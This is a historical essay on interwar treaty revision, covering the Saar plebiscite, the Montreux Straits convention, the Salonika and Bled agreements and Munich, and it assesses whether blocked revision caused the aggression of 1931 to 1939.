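On 13 January 1935 Saar voters chose between Germany, France and continued League government. About nine in ten chose Germany, and the League handed over the territory on 1 March. This was the only sizeable territory transferred to Germany peacefully and under international supervision, so it looks like the best evidence for peaceful revision.

The Saar vote, however, carried out the Treaty of Versailles without changing its terms. The treaty had provided for a vote after fifteen years of League administration, followed by a decision by the League Council. Kunz accepted that the return of the Saar "certainly involved a 'change'", but he pointed out that it followed from the treaty and used the treaty's own procedure. France had consented in 1919 and did not have to be persuaded again in 1935, and the treaty allowed the Council to decide Saar matters by majority.

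The early evacuation of the Rhineland resembles the Saar case because the treaty already provided for the troops to leave, but Germany could not demand the earlier date, so France had to agree to it in 1929. The Saar case offers little evidence of whether a state would give up territory on request, but it suggests that a transfer is easier when the parties fix the date and the method before either knows the result.

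### Turkey's request to fortify the Straits

The most complete case of revision by agreement concerns the Turkish Straits, the Dardanelles and the Bosphorus, which connect the Mediterranean to the Black Sea. After the Treaty of Sèvres failed, Turkey negotiated a new peace at Lausanne in 1923. A separate convention barred Turkey from fortifying the shores of the Straits and set up an international commission to supervise the passage of warships.

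In exchange, Article 18 of the convention guaranteed Turkey that France, Britain, Italy and Japan would act together, by whatever means the League Council decided, if an attack or a threat of war endangered the Straits. The Soviet foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, told the Lausanne conference that the guarantee was illusory because no attacker would wait for the Council to finish deliberating. Lubenoff (1936) quotes his speech in *Die Neuregelung der Meerengenfrage*, a detailed account of the later revision in a German law journal.

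Turkey first tried to reopen the question of the Straits at the disarmament talks of May 1933. Its worries grew in March 1934, when Mussolini said that Italy's historic aims lay in Asia and Africa. Italians explained that he could not have meant Turkey, which was in Europe. This probably did not reassure Turkey, since its capital and most of its land were in Asia. Washington soon heard that Turkey wanted a revision, and *The Chargé in Italy (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* reports that the American embassy had asked the Italian foreign ministry for its attitude. When Turkey raised the Straits in the League Council in April 1935, only the Soviet delegate supported it.

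Turkey made its formal request on 11 April 1936, five weeks after Germany had sent troops into the Rhineland without seeking agreement. The French text is in *Die Note der türkischen Regierung vom 11. April 1936 an die Signatarmächte* (1936). Turkey argued that Europe had been moving towards disarmament in 1923, but that navies, air forces and fortifications were now growing. It said that the Black Sea was calm but the Mediterranean was not, and that recent crises had shown that collective action came too late. It also doubted that the guarantors would cooperate, given their position towards the League. Turkey did not name the guarantors it had in mind, but Japan had left the League and Italy was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia.

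Turkey added a legal argument that was harder to answer. The signatories had declared in 1923 that the guarantee was an integral part of the clauses on demilitarisation and free passage. If the guarantee had become "uncertain and inoperative", Turkey had lost what it had received in return for leaving the shores undefended. The convention also covered only peace and war, and had no rule for a period when war was threatening, when Turkey would most need to prepare.

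Turkey's case would have suited Article 19. Turkey had been a League member since 1932, and it described a clause that had lost its effect because conditions had changed, which was close to how the jurists of 1921 had defined "inapplicable". Turkey informed the League's secretary-general but sent its request to the signatories and offered to open talks. It also hinted that it might have to act on its own responsibility.

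The timing of Turkey's proposal helped. The New Zealand Herald's *Turkey and the Straits* (1936) praised the "strictly correct procedure" and called the moment opportune for Turkey and perhaps for Britain. Britain replied within five days. According to Hansard (1936), the reply began by noting a Turkish assurance about the limits of the proposed revision. In May the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons only that Turkey relied on "changed political and military circumstances". Hansard also records that another member promptly asked whether Italy had threatened to attack Turkey.

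### The Montreux conference

The conference met at Montreux in Switzerland from 22 June to 20 July 1936. Every signatory of the 1923 convention except Italy sent a delegation. The Soviet Union also attended, although it had never ratified the convention. Titulescu, for Romania, and Politis, for Greece, supported the request but insisted that this was not a territorial revision and that taking part did not affect their governments' opposition to revision in general. Their caution shows that they took the danger of a precedent seriously and thought it began with territorial revision.

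The delegates hardly disputed Turkey's right to fortify the Straits. They argued mainly about the passage of warships. The Soviet Union wanted its own navy to pass freely through the Straits and the warships of outside powers at war to be kept out of the Black Sea. Britain, with Japan's support, wanted equal treatment for all countries at war. Turkey stayed out of the quarrel as far as it could, and the Soviet press attacked it for doing so.

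Under the compromise, the Straits are closed to the warships of countries at war while Turkey is at peace, apart from ships returning to their bases and ships acting under the Covenant or under an assistance treaty that binds Turkey. The Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936) has the full text. Most of the gains went to Turkey:

- A protocol allowed it to remilitarise the Straits immediately, before the convention came into force.
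- It took over the functions of the international commission.
- If it was at war, or thought itself in imminent danger of war, it could decide which warships passed. In the second case it had to stop if two thirds of the League Council and a majority of the signatories found its measures unjustified.

The Soviet Union could send large warships to the Mediterranean one at a time. Outside powers could keep no more than 30,000 tons of warships in the Black Sea in peacetime, or up to 45,000 if the local fleets grew, and those ships could stay no longer than 21 days. Britain made concessions on the assistance treaties but kept free passage for merchant ships indefinitely. An annex accommodated even a minor Japanese interest by letting two of three old training ships visit the Straits together and counting the pair as 15,000 tons, although any two of them displaced more than 18,000.

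The parties also included a procedure for revising the new convention, probably, as Lubenoff suggests, because of what they had just been through. Every five years, any party may propose amendments if one or two others, depending on the article, support it. If diplomacy fails, a conference must meet. Most changes require unanimity, but three quarters of the parties can change the limits on warship tonnage if they include three quarters of the Black Sea states and Turkey itself. Turkey could therefore block such a change alone, but the Soviet Union, as one of four Black Sea signatories, could not. The convention had an initial term of twenty years, and a party that wanted to end it would have to send delegates to a conference on its replacement.

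### Going ahead without Italy

Italy stayed away from the conference while it was under sanctions, and it reserved all its rights under the 1923 convention. The Turkish foreign minister, Tevfik Rüştü Aras, told the delegates that Turkey could rearm the Straits without Italy's signature and that he would not seek it. The final text still left the convention open to any signatory of the Lausanne peace treaty, which meant Italy. Two years later Turkey had its Balkan allies suggest that Italy join, and Italy joined on 2 May 1938, as *Die Völkerrechtliche Lage auf dem Balkan* (1938) reports.

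Lubenoff remarked that most of the governments at Montreux had always insisted that a treaty could end only with the consent of every party, yet they replaced the 1923 Straits Convention without Italy's. He was writing in a German law journal in 1936, when Germans had reason to welcome such criticism, but the inconsistency was real. The usual defence is that states may change a treaty among themselves if the absent party keeps whatever rights it had. Lubenoff left open how far Italy could still rely on those rights.

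This was a way round the unanimity rule that no claimant had found at Geneva, but whether it worked depended on who held the territory in question. Italy did not hold the shores of the Straits, so Turkey could carry out the agreement without its help. If Poland had stayed away from a conference on the Corridor, the other states could have agreed to revise the treaty, but Poland would still have held the land.

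### Egypt and the British bases

On 26 August 1936, five weeks after Montreux, Britain and Egypt signed a treaty of alliance that Kunz cites in his discussion of revision, although it changed no peace treaty. Britain had declared Egypt independent in 1922 but reserved the country's defence, imperial communications, the protection of foreigners and the Sudan for later agreement, and British troops had stayed in Cairo and Alexandria.

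Under the 1936 treaty Britain ended its military occupation and agreed to withdraw its peacetime garrison to the Suez Canal zone, with a limit of 10,000 soldiers and 400 pilots. It also promised to support Egypt's entry into the League, which followed in May 1937. Egypt accepted the bases and the alliance for at least twenty years. The treaty let Britain keep its hold on the canal, which it needed most, and made Egypt more willing to host British forces while Italian armies stood in Libya to the west and Ethiopia to the south.

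A second conference at Montreux, in 1937, arranged to end foreigners' legal privileges in Egypt. China had complained of much the same privileges at Geneva in 1925. It recovered control of its customs duties by 1930 through separate treaties with the powers concerned, but foreign courts remained in China until the 1940s.

### Salonika and Bled

In 1938 the Balkan Entente, which defended the peace settlement in south-eastern Europe, agreed to give up the limits on Bulgaria's army. Its members, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia, signed an agreement with Bulgaria at Salonika on 31 July. All five states renounced force against one another and stopped applying the military clauses of the Treaty of Neuilly, which had limited Bulgaria to an army of 20,000 volunteers. They also stopped applying the 1923 convention that had demilitarised the frontiers of Thrace, so Greece and Turkey could put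 troops back on their borders there.

Accounts differ on who initiated the agreement. The Bulgarian news agency BTA's article *July 31, 1938* says Britain did, with French support, because both countries wanted a barrier to German and Italian expansion. The German account, *Die Völkerrechtliche Lage auf dem Balkan*, credits Yugoslavia and Turkey, relying partly on a Belgrade newspaper close to the Yugoslav prime minister.

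The Balkan states kept the great powers informed but did not consult the other signatories of Neuilly beforehand. Italy and France formally approved in September. The UK Parliament's *Exchange of Notes between His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom* (1938) dates Britain's notes with Bulgaria to 12 August, while the German journal puts formal British consent in December. Either way, the neighbours agreed first and the rest approved afterwards, roughly the reverse of what Article 19 envisaged.

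The concession was smaller than it looked because Bulgaria was already breaking the limits and the Entente had been ignoring the violations. Bulgaria did not renounce its claims in return, and it still expected an outlet to the Aegean, which only Greece could provide. *Το σύμφωνο της Θεσσαλονίκης της 31ης Ιουλίου 1938*, a study of the agreement, concludes that Bulgaria took the concession as a sign of western weakness and continued to rely on Germany for its territorial aims.

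Hungary's case was similar but less successful. On 23 August 1938, after a meeting at Bled in Yugoslavia, the Little Entente announced provisional agreements that recognised Hungary's equal right to arm and renounced force on both sides. *Les accords de Bled* (Boisdron 2014) traces the negotiations through French diplomatic papers. The three allies had considered such a concession as early as May 1933. In April 1937 they offered it in exchange for non-aggression pacts, but the Hungarian foreign minister, Kálmán Kánya, regarded rearmament as an accomplished fact and would not make concessions in return. He wanted better treatment for the Hungarian minorities in exchange for a promise not to attack. Romania refused until Germany's annexation of Austria in March 1938 frightened it into reconsidering.

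Hungary agreed on texts about minorities with Yugoslavia and Romania but not with Czechoslovakia, and it maintained that the renunciation of force depended on these texts. On 25 August Kánya told the German foreign minister that Hungary's demands on Czechoslovakia were excessive enough to keep the agreement from taking effect. He may have exaggerated, since he was defending himself against German reproaches, and French diplomats had earlier thought Hungary sincere. Boisdron judges that the agreements contained no real commitments, and the Munich settlement superseded them within six weeks.

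### Which claims agreement could meet

| Change | At stake | Claimant's leverage | Timing | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reparations, 1924–32 | Money | It could default | In stages over eight years | The creditors |
| Rhineland, 1930 | Foreign troops | Acceptance of the Young Plan | Four and a half years early | Britain, France and Belgium |
| Equality of rights, 1932 | Arms, in principle | Absence from the Disarmament Conference | 13 years after Versailles | Britain, France and Italy |
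| Montreux, 1936 | Arms and control of the Straits | It could have acted alone | 13 years after Lausanne | The other signatories, in practice without Italy |
| Egypt, 1936 | Bases | Britain wanted its cooperation | 14 years after independence | Britain |
| Salonika, 1938 | Arms | It was already rearming | 19 years after Neuilly | Four neighbours, then the powers |
| Bled, 1938 | Arms | It was already rearming | 18 years after Trianon | Three neighbours; never completed |

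In every case in the table, the claimant wanted more control over something within its own borders, such as its budget, its army or its coast. The other side gave up income, influence or security, but no land or citizens. The claimant could also take many of these things without permission, by defaulting or by moving troops on its own soil, so the other side had little to gain by refusing.

Turkey, Egypt, Bulgaria and Hungary were helped by the fact that their opponents had come to fear another country more. Britain and the Balkan states worried about Italy, the Little Entente worried about Germany, and a former enemy with a larger army might be useful. Germany could not benefit in this way because France and its allies feared it most. Military strength alone does not explain who succeeded, since Egypt and Bulgaria were weak and got most of what they asked for on bases and arms, while Germany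 was far stronger and got only a formula on arms.

The revisions also came late. Reparations came down while Germany was still a republic, but the final cut and the declaration on equality both came in the seven months before Hitler became chancellor. The limits on Bulgarian and Hungarian arms hardly mattered by the time agreements were reached on them.

No such agreement satisfied a claim to inhabited land that another European state held and wanted to keep. Germany did not recover the Corridor, Danzig or any of its colonies, Hungary did not recover the Hungarian-speaking districts across its border apart from a few villages, and Bulgaria did not recover its Aegean coast. The nearest exception was outside Europe, where France ceded the district of Alexandretta to Turkey in June 1939. But the district belonged to Syria, which France governed under a League mandate, and the Syrians had no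 say in the transfer.

A union of Austria and Germany is a separate case, because it would have taken no land from any other state. The peace treaties allowed it if the League Council consented. But when the two governments proposed only a customs union in March 1931, France and Czechoslovakia objected because it would have made Germany stronger, and France used Austria's need for foreign credit to press it to give up the plan. Germany and Austria dropped the plan that September, two days before the Permanent Court advised, by eight votes to seven, that it breached Austria's earlier undertakings.

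## The turn to force and whether blocked revision caused it

In April 1933 Attlee told the House of Commons that the western democracies had helped Hitler to power by refusing Stresemann's claims. Many people made similar arguments over the next six years, including the governments that were using force. Japan, Italy and Germany nearly always pointed to a grievance when they broke a treaty, but these justifications are not a reliable guide to what they wanted.

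### The acts of force, 1931 to 1939

The table lists the main obligations that each act broke, including some under two treaties not yet discussed. In the Nine-Power Treaty of 1922, Japan and seven other powers promised China that they would respect its territory. In the Pact of Paris of 1928, most of the world's governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy.

| Date | Act | Main obligations broken | What the government claimed |
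|---|---|---|---|
| September 1931 | Japan begins to occupy Manchuria | Covenant, Articles 10 and 12; Nine-Power Treaty; Pact of Paris | Self-defence after an explosion on a Japanese-run railway |
| October 1933 | Germany gives notice to the League | None at the time | The armed powers refused to disarm |
| March 1935 | Germany restores conscription | Treaty of Versailles, Article 173 | Germany had disarmed and the others had not |
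| October 1935 | Italy invades Ethiopia | Covenant, Articles 10 and 12; a 1928 treaty of friendship; Pact of Paris | Defence of its colonies against a barbarous neighbour |
| March 1936 | Germany sends troops into the Rhineland | Treaty of Versailles, Articles 42 and 43; Locarno | France's pact with the Soviet Union had already broken Locarno |
| March 1938 | Germany annexes Austria | Treaty of Versailles, Article 80; a 1936 promise to respect Austrian sovereignty | Austrians wanted union and had asked for troops |
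| September 1938 | Germany obtains the Sudetenland at Munich | The threat of war ran against the Pact of Paris and a 1925 arbitration treaty | Self-determination for German-speakers |
| November 1938 | Hungary gains land by the First Vienna Award | None in form | Both sides had accepted arbitration |
| March 1939 | Germany occupies Prague | Munich agreement; 1925 arbitration treaty | The Czech president had asked for protection |
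| September 1939 | Germany invades Poland | Pact of Paris; 1925 arbitration treaty | Polish attacks and the persecution of Germans |

Some of these claims were false. Japanese officers had set off the explosion near Mukden themselves, and German agents staged one of the "Polish attacks". Göring had dictated the Austrian request for troops by telephone.

The League still considered Japan's claim of self-defence carefully. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* reported that a League commission under the Earl of Lytton found that the operations of that first night were not legitimate self-defence. In February 1933 the Assembly accepted that the officers on the spot might have believed they were defending themselves, but rejected that explanation for the campaign as a whole, according to Time's *The League World v Japan*. Japan's delegate had spoken in 1932 of "temporary measures of protection",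 according to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand. In September 1932 Japan recognised Manchuria, which it controlled, as the independent state of Manchukuo.

Germany's complaint about disarmament was much better founded. In its proclamation of 16 March 1935, Germany said it had carried out its treaty duties while "the carrying out was totally lacking on the other side", according to UPI's *Hitler orders military conscription in Germany* (1935). Germany also said it had been ready to accept MacDonald's disarmament plan, but other powers had wrecked the plan. The State Department's *Recruiting and military training (Art. 173 to 179)* prints the new German law under the treaty article it broke, which banned compulsory military service.

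Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build up to 35 percent of British tonnage, well beyond the limits in the peace treaty. Other governments could see that Germany had won this concession soon after an open breach of the treaty, whereas years of bargaining over arms had produced only a formula about equality.

Germany gave lawful notice of withdrawal from the League, but by October 1935 it plainly had not fulfilled its obligations, as a departing member was required to do. The League treated it as having left anyway. In March 1936, Hitler offered to rejoin as his troops entered the Rhineland, and said he expected friendly talks on colonies and on separating the Covenant from the Treaty of Versailles. Separating the two was a reasonable request, but nothing came of the offer.

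Austria's membership ended more abruptly. According to the US State Department, Germany informed the secretary-general on 18 March 1938 that Austria had "ceased to be a member". The Assembly decided that this was not a notice of withdrawal, but it did not ask for Austria's contributions after that date.

### Munich and the Vienna Award

Munich was the first time a European state gave up a large inhabited territory in response to a claim for revision. On 29 September 1938 the leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France met there, the same four powers that had signed Mussolini's empty pact in 1933. They agreed to give Germany the border districts of Czechoslovakia, where nearly three million German-speakers and about 700,000 Czechs lived. German troops would move in by stages from 1 October.

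The written terms of the Munich Agreement looked like peaceful change. They provided for an international commission to draw the final frontier, plebiscites in doubtful districts, and a right for individuals to move into or out of the transferred land. Britain and France offered to guarantee the new frontier, which no one had been willing to do for Poland. Czechoslovakia accepted the terms on 30 September.

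But it did so because the alternative was invasion. In May Hitler had ordered his army to be ready to attack by 1 October, and the agreement's timetable was built around that date. On 21 September Britain and France had told the Czechoslovak government that they would not fight for it if it refused to give up the land and war followed. No Czechoslovak delegate took part in the negotiations. A state meaningfully consents to revision only if it can refuse without war following. Czechoslovakia in 1938 lacked the freedom to refuse that Poland had in 1925 and 1933.

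Kunz, writing just afterwards, did not make this distinction. He added "the Munich Conference and the Vienna Arbitration" to a list of recent revisions that included the agreements at Salonika and Bled. But in a 1973 treaty, West Germany and Czechoslovakia agreed that the Munich agreement was void.

The safeguards failed almost at once. No plebiscite took place, and the commission mostly accepted German demands. Germany and Italy were to join the guarantee once Czechoslovakia had settled the claims of its Polish and Hungarian minorities, but they never did. Poland took the district of Teschen by ultimatum in the first days of October, which bore out the warning from defenders of the peace settlement that one revision would lead to another.

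Hungary first negotiated with Czechoslovakia. When the talks broke down in October, the two governments asked Germany and Italy to decide and promised in advance to accept the result. Under the First Vienna Award of 2 November, Hungary received about 12,000 square kilometres with more than 850,000 inhabitants, most of them Hungarian-speakers. This was close to the moderate version of its claim, which Rothermere had publicised in 1927. The arbitrators had not consulted the inhabitants, and Czechoslovakia was in no position to reject their decision. Britain and France took no part, although the Munich agreement had provided for another meeting of all four powers if the minorities question remained open.

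Hitler had called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe. On 15 March 1939 he occupied Bohemia and Moravia, after threatening the Czech president, Emil Hácha, with the bombing of Prague. More than seven million people lived in the two regions, nearly all of them Czech, and none of the principles Germans had used against the peace treaties could justify the occupation.

### Britain's offer on raw materials

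By the mid-1930s Germany, Italy and Japan all described themselves as countries short of land and raw materials, shut out by the British and French empires. This made some of their critics uneasy. The Australian war historian C. E. W. Bean asked in Headway (1935), the magazine of Britain's League of Nations Union, how the British could keep what they had won in earlier wars and tell others that it was now too late. He wanted the League to take over guardianship of all colonial peoples, with free trade for everyone.

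The British government offered much less. Sir Samuel Hoare, the foreign secretary, spoke to the Assembly on 11 September 1935, when Italy was about to attack Ethiopia. Most of his speech, which Headway printed in full, promised collective resistance to aggression. But he also said that "elasticity, where elasticity is required, is also a part of security". Changes had to come by consent, he said, and only when they were really necessary and the time was ripe. He warned that a government could stir up national feeling by propaganda, so the passion behind a claim did not show that the claim was just.

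Hoare's one concrete proposal was an inquiry into raw materials from colonies, protectorates and mandates. He considered the problem economic rather than territorial, and his government hardly believed there was a shortage. As far as he knew, no colony was refusing to sell to anyone, and the producers' real trouble was low prices. He added that a calm inquiry was impossible under the threat of war, so he was asking Italy to call off its invasion in return for the inquiry.

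A telegram from Geneva in *Raw Materials*, an article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, reported speculation that Hoare's offer went further and that he meant to revise some of the mandates, perhaps for Germany's benefit as well as Italy's. According to another telegram in the same archive, the Italians at Geneva were "painfully impressed" and asked why Britain was so hard on an old friend when it had been so weak towards Japan and Germany.

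The Assembly did not ask for the inquiry until October 1936, five months after Italian troops had taken Addis Ababa. The committee reported in September 1937, two years after Hoare's speech. The League of Nations' *Report of the Committee for the Study of the Problem* (1937) notes that the committee had a Japanese member but no German or Italian expert, so two of the three main complainants took no part.

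The committee decided that the ownership of territory was outside its task. It found that colonies mattered less to trade than people thought. By its rough calculation, they had 12.5 percent of the world's population but produced only about 3 percent of its commercially important raw materials. Only rubber, palm oil and copra came wholly or almost wholly from colonies, and of these only rubber was very important to industry. In the committee's view, countries short of materials had far more trouble paying for them than finding supplies.

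The report suggested that some countries would have had less trouble paying if they had spent less on arms. The Soviet member, Rosenblum, wanted to state this more bluntly and to refuse financial help to any country that might use it for war. The other proposals were sensible but slow. They included short-term credits between central banks, lower tariffs and fewer trade preferences within empires.

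Eden, by then foreign secretary, replied on 20 September 1937 that Britain would discuss reducing particular preferences in its colonies where these unduly restricted trade, but would keep the principle of colonial preference, according to a report at the National Library of New Zealand. The following April, a month after Germany annexed Austria, a speaker in the House of Lords was still citing the committee's figures and pressing for action (Hansard 1938). The committee was probably right that colonies would not have solved the complainants' economic problems, but it could not help with their political complaint about who owned the colonies.

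### The causal claim, premise by premise

The argument that blocked revision caused the turn to force has four premises, and each leads to predictions that the record can contradict.

| Premise | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The grievances were real | The states that turned to force were the ones the settlement had hurt, and their demands matched their losses |
| Lawful revision was closed | Claimants gained little by negotiation, and states with good access to the League stayed peaceful |
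| Its closure discredited the moderates | Support for extremists rose after refusals and fell after concessions |
| States therefore chose force | Leaders named the refused claims as their aims in private, and an offer to meet those claims would have satisfied them |

A case must pass all four tests to support the claim fully. Even then, growing strength could explain the same pattern, because a state that is becoming stronger may demand more and fight more readily whether or not anyone has refused it before. The best evidence is therefore what leaders told their own side and what they did when offered what they had asked for.

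### German voters and the moderates

Weimar Germany's record contradicts a broad version of the second premise. Between 1924 and 1932 Germany negotiated lower reparations, an early end to the occupation of the Rhineland and a permanent seat on the League Council. The premise is true only of the eastern frontier, where Germany got nothing, and, in practice, of arms.

The third premise, that refusals to revise the treaty produced the Nazi vote, can be checked against election results. If it were true, the vote should have grown when German diplomacy was failing.

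| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Registered unemployed | Latest success abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 1.3 million | Council seat, September 1926 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 3.0 million | Last French troops leave, June 1930 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 5.4 million | Lausanne agreement on reparations, July 1932 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 5.4 million | The same |

The Nazi vote followed unemployment much more closely than diplomacy, and its two big jumps came within weeks of two of the largest concessions Germany ever received. The men who brought Hitler into office in January 1933 were not moderates whom the Allies had denied any concessions. Franz von Papen, who did most to arrange Hitler's appointment, had led the German delegation at Lausanne.

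Some evidence still supports the premise. In 1929 German nationalists campaigned against the Young Plan because of its long schedule of payments, and the campaign gave Hitler respectable allies and national publicity. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, cut spending and raised taxes during the slump, partly to convince the creditors that Germany could not pay. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà et al., 2021) found that the Nazis did better in places where these measures hit harder. Cancelling reparations earlier might therefore have reduced the Nazi vote. The failure of the customs union with Austria in September 1931 also publicly humiliated Brüning.

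Both points concern money and trade in the two worst years of the depression. Neither is evidence that a concession on the Polish Corridor, the claim the status quo powers refused most firmly, would have kept Hitler out of power. Such a concession might have helped Stresemann's reputation in the 1920s, but his successors would still have faced three million unemployed in 1930.

### What Hitler said he wanted

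The fourth premise depends mostly on Hitler, who made the decisions for war in Europe. In public he demanded equality, self-determination and the end of the "dictate" of Versailles. In *Mein Kampf* he had already called restoring the 1914 frontiers a political absurdity because he considered them too small. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, he told senior commanders that Germany might use its recovered power to conquer living space in the east and Germanise it ruthlessly.

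The fullest statement comes from a meeting on 5 November 1937, eight weeks after the raw materials report. Hitler spoke to his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the army, navy and air force, and asked them to treat his words as his testament if he died. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, recorded the meeting five days later in *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937).

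Hitler argued that Germany had 85 million people of German race and too little farmland to feed them. He rejected self-sufficiency, and he thought trade too insecure because Britain controlled the sea routes. He therefore wanted more farmland, in Europe rather than in colonies. He said it was understandable that this quest had met with no interest "at Geneva or among the satiated nations". He concluded that Germany could solve its problem only by force, and that it had to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest because other countries were rearming and its lead would shrink.

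The first targets were Austria and Czechoslovakia. Hitler mentioned the decline of Germanism in both countries, but he also calculated that they would provide food for five or six million people and recruits for about twelve divisions if Germany expelled a million people from Austria and two million from Czechoslovakia. The record of his speech never mentions the Treaty of Versailles. The speech is also hard to reconcile with the colonial campaign that his economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, was waging abroad. Hitler thought Britain would at best offer someone else's colonies, such as Portuguese Angola, and that serious talks could wait until Germany was armed and Britain was in difficulties.

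In March 1938 the British ambassador proposed to Hitler that Germany share in a new colonial system in central Africa. Hitler answered that the colonial question could wait for years, and ten days later he annexed Austria.

Munich is a harder test of the causal claim, because Hitler got his public demand in full and took Prague within six months. A defender can reply that Munich rewarded threats, so it does not show how Germany would have responded to an earlier and freer concession. That is a fair point about Germany in general, but Hitler's own statements weaken it in his case. On 23 May 1939 he told his commanders that Danzig was not the real issue in the quarrel with Poland, and that Germany needed to expand its living space in the east. In August, according to notes of another speech, he said he feared only a last-minute offer of mediation.

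### Japan and Italy on the Council

Japan and Italy fit the first two premises poorly. Both were victors in the First World War with permanent seats on the League Council, and no other revisionist state had better access to lawful procedure.

In Manchuria the roles were reversed. Japan had acquired its railway and leased territory there under older treaties, which China wanted changed. Japan's chief delegate, Yosuke Matsuoka (1933), reminded the Assembly in *Japan's Case in the Sino-Japanese Dispute* that China had campaigned vigorously against the "unequal treaties" before September 1931, and complained that the Chinese had wanted to drive Japan out of Manchuria altogether. The Japanese army was therefore partly defending treaty rights against a demand for revision, though it went on to seize far more than the treaties had granted.

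Matsuoka also left no room for a negotiated change. He said that every nation had some questions on which it could not compromise, and that for Japan Manchuria was one of them, "a question of life and death". He accused the League of dealing in fictions because, in his view, China was hardly a state. He asked whether Americans would accept international control of the Panama Canal Zone, or the British of Egypt. The comparison was an effective debating point against the other empires, but it was an argument for Japan to have what they had, which Article 19 could not have provided.

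In any case, the League offered Japan considerable concessions. The US State Department notes that the Lytton commission made detailed proposals for a new relationship between China and Japan, which the Assembly adopted. The commission's report recommended that China recognise Japan's interests in Manchuria as facts that "cannot be ignored", according to Time. China said it accepted the recommendations, but Japan refused them.

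The third premise fits Japan a little better. Foreign minister Kijūrō Shidehara had pursued conciliation in China in the 1920s, and nationalists ridiculed him for it as the depression closed foreign markets and the Chinese boycotted Japanese goods. The peace conference had rejected Japan's racial equality clause, and the United States had barred Japanese immigrants in 1924. These insults weakened the moderates. But Japanese officers began the occupation of Manchuria without the cabinet's permission, and they worried more about Chinese nationalism than about anything the League had refused.

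Italy's case for taking Ethiopia had even less to do with revision. Ethiopia had neither lost anything to Italy nor gained anything from it in 1919. It was an independent League member, and Italy had supported its admission in 1923. Mussolini ordered preparations for the total conquest of Ethiopia on 30 December 1934, more than eight months before Hoare spoke at Geneva.

Meanwhile Mussolini turned down a series of concessions. In June 1935 Eden proposed that Ethiopia cede part of the Ogaden to Italy and receive a port in British Somaliland in return. In August Italy flatly rejected a plan Britain and France had worked out in Paris. A League committee revised the plan in September, adding possible territorial concessions by Britain and France, but Headway's correspondent thought its main purpose was to give Mussolini a way to back down. Freda White, in the same magazine, wrote that the smaller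 states feared the Council would appease Italy by letting it annex Ethiopia under League cover. Their fear proved justified in December, when Hoare and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Mussolini large parts of Ethiopia. Hoare had to resign when the plan leaked. Italy could thus have obtained revision at a third party's expense, but Mussolini wanted more.

### Hungary and Turkey

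Hungary, with its lost districts and its neighbours united against it, fits the first two premises better than any other state. But it did not start a war on its own, and for most of the period its army was too weak for it to do so.

Hungary turned instead to the governments that could get it territory. During the August 1938 visit to Germany on which Kánya played down the Bled agreements, Hitler urged the Hungarians to join an attack on Czechoslovakia, saying that those who wanted to share the meal had to help with the cooking. They declined, saying they were not ready. Three months later they took the land that Germany and Italy awarded them. In March 1939, as Germany occupied Prague, Hungary seized Sub-Carpathia by force. In 1940 a second award gave it northern Transylvania. Hungary signed a treaty of eternal friendship with Yugoslavia in December 1940, but in April 1941 it joined the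 German invasion of that country, a decision over which its prime minister, Pál Teleki, killed himself.

Each gain made Hungary more dependent on Germany, because nobody else would defend the new frontiers. If Hungary had recovered its border districts by agreement in the 1920s, it would have needed Germany less. It might still have wanted the rest of its lost territory, as its neighbours always suspected. But Hungary clearly aligned with Germany after being refused revision, and it is the strongest case for the claim that blocked revision caused the turn to force.

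Turkey's case is consistent with the claim that blocked revision led states to use force, but does little to prove it. Turkey had a grievance over the Straits, obtained a hearing at Montreux and did not fight. But its aims had been narrow since 1923, and the government that asked for Montreux was not planning an empire. Its peaceful behaviour may have been at least as much a cause of others' agreement to revision as a result of it.

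### A. J. P. Taylor and his critics

The best-known historian who supports the claim is A. J. P. Taylor, in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). Taylor thought that the settlement of 1919 had left Germany united, resentful and potentially the strongest state in Europe, and that most people soon stopped believing the settlement was just. He argued that any German government would have tried to undo it, and that Hitler largely continued his predecessors' foreign policy. In Taylor's account, Hitler had no timetable, waited for others to make mistakes, and did not intend to fight the war that began in 1939.

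Taylor's best evidence is the German proposal to Poland in the winter of 1938–39. Germany asked for Danzig and a German-controlled road and railway across the Corridor, and offered to recognise the rest of the frontier. This was less than Stresemann had wanted. Poland refused, Britain gave Poland a guarantee, and war followed over what Taylor considered one of Germany's more reasonable claims. If the proposal was sincere, the war did begin with a blocked revision.

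The answer depends on what else Germany wanted from Poland. Germany was also pressing Poland to join the Anti-Comintern Pact, which would have made Poland a junior partner against the Soviet Union. Polish ministers had good reason to doubt a German promise about frontiers. When the pressure became acute in late March 1939, Germany had just destroyed Czechoslovakia, even though Hitler had said he did not want its remaining territory. *Locarno A Collection Of Documents* includes the non-aggression agreement that Germany and Poland signed in January 1934, which was meant to last ten years but which Hitler renounced after five.

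The prosecution at Nuremberg presented Hossbach's record on 26 November 1945 as the plan for attacking Austria and Czechoslovakia, according to the transcript at PHDN (1945). Taylor replied that Hitler had been daydreaming and had called the meeting to win over conservatives worried about the cost of rearmament. He had a point about the details, since Hitler expected to move if France fell into civil war or fought Italy, and neither happened. The men at the meeting also did not all agree on a plan, as Hitler's war minister and army chief objected that Britain and France must not become enemies.

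Hugh Trevor-Roper, in a review the same year, objected that Taylor had set aside everything Hitler wrote and said about conquest in the east from the 1920s onwards. Trevor-Roper's argument is stronger. One can discount a single set of notes, but the statements of 1933, 1937 and May 1939 agree with one another and with *Mein Kampf*, and Hitler acted on them in 1941. Gerhard Weinberg supported this reading with evidence from the German archives in his two-volume study of Hitler's foreign policy (1970 and 1980). He also argued that Hitler regretted Munich because it had denied him the war he wanted.

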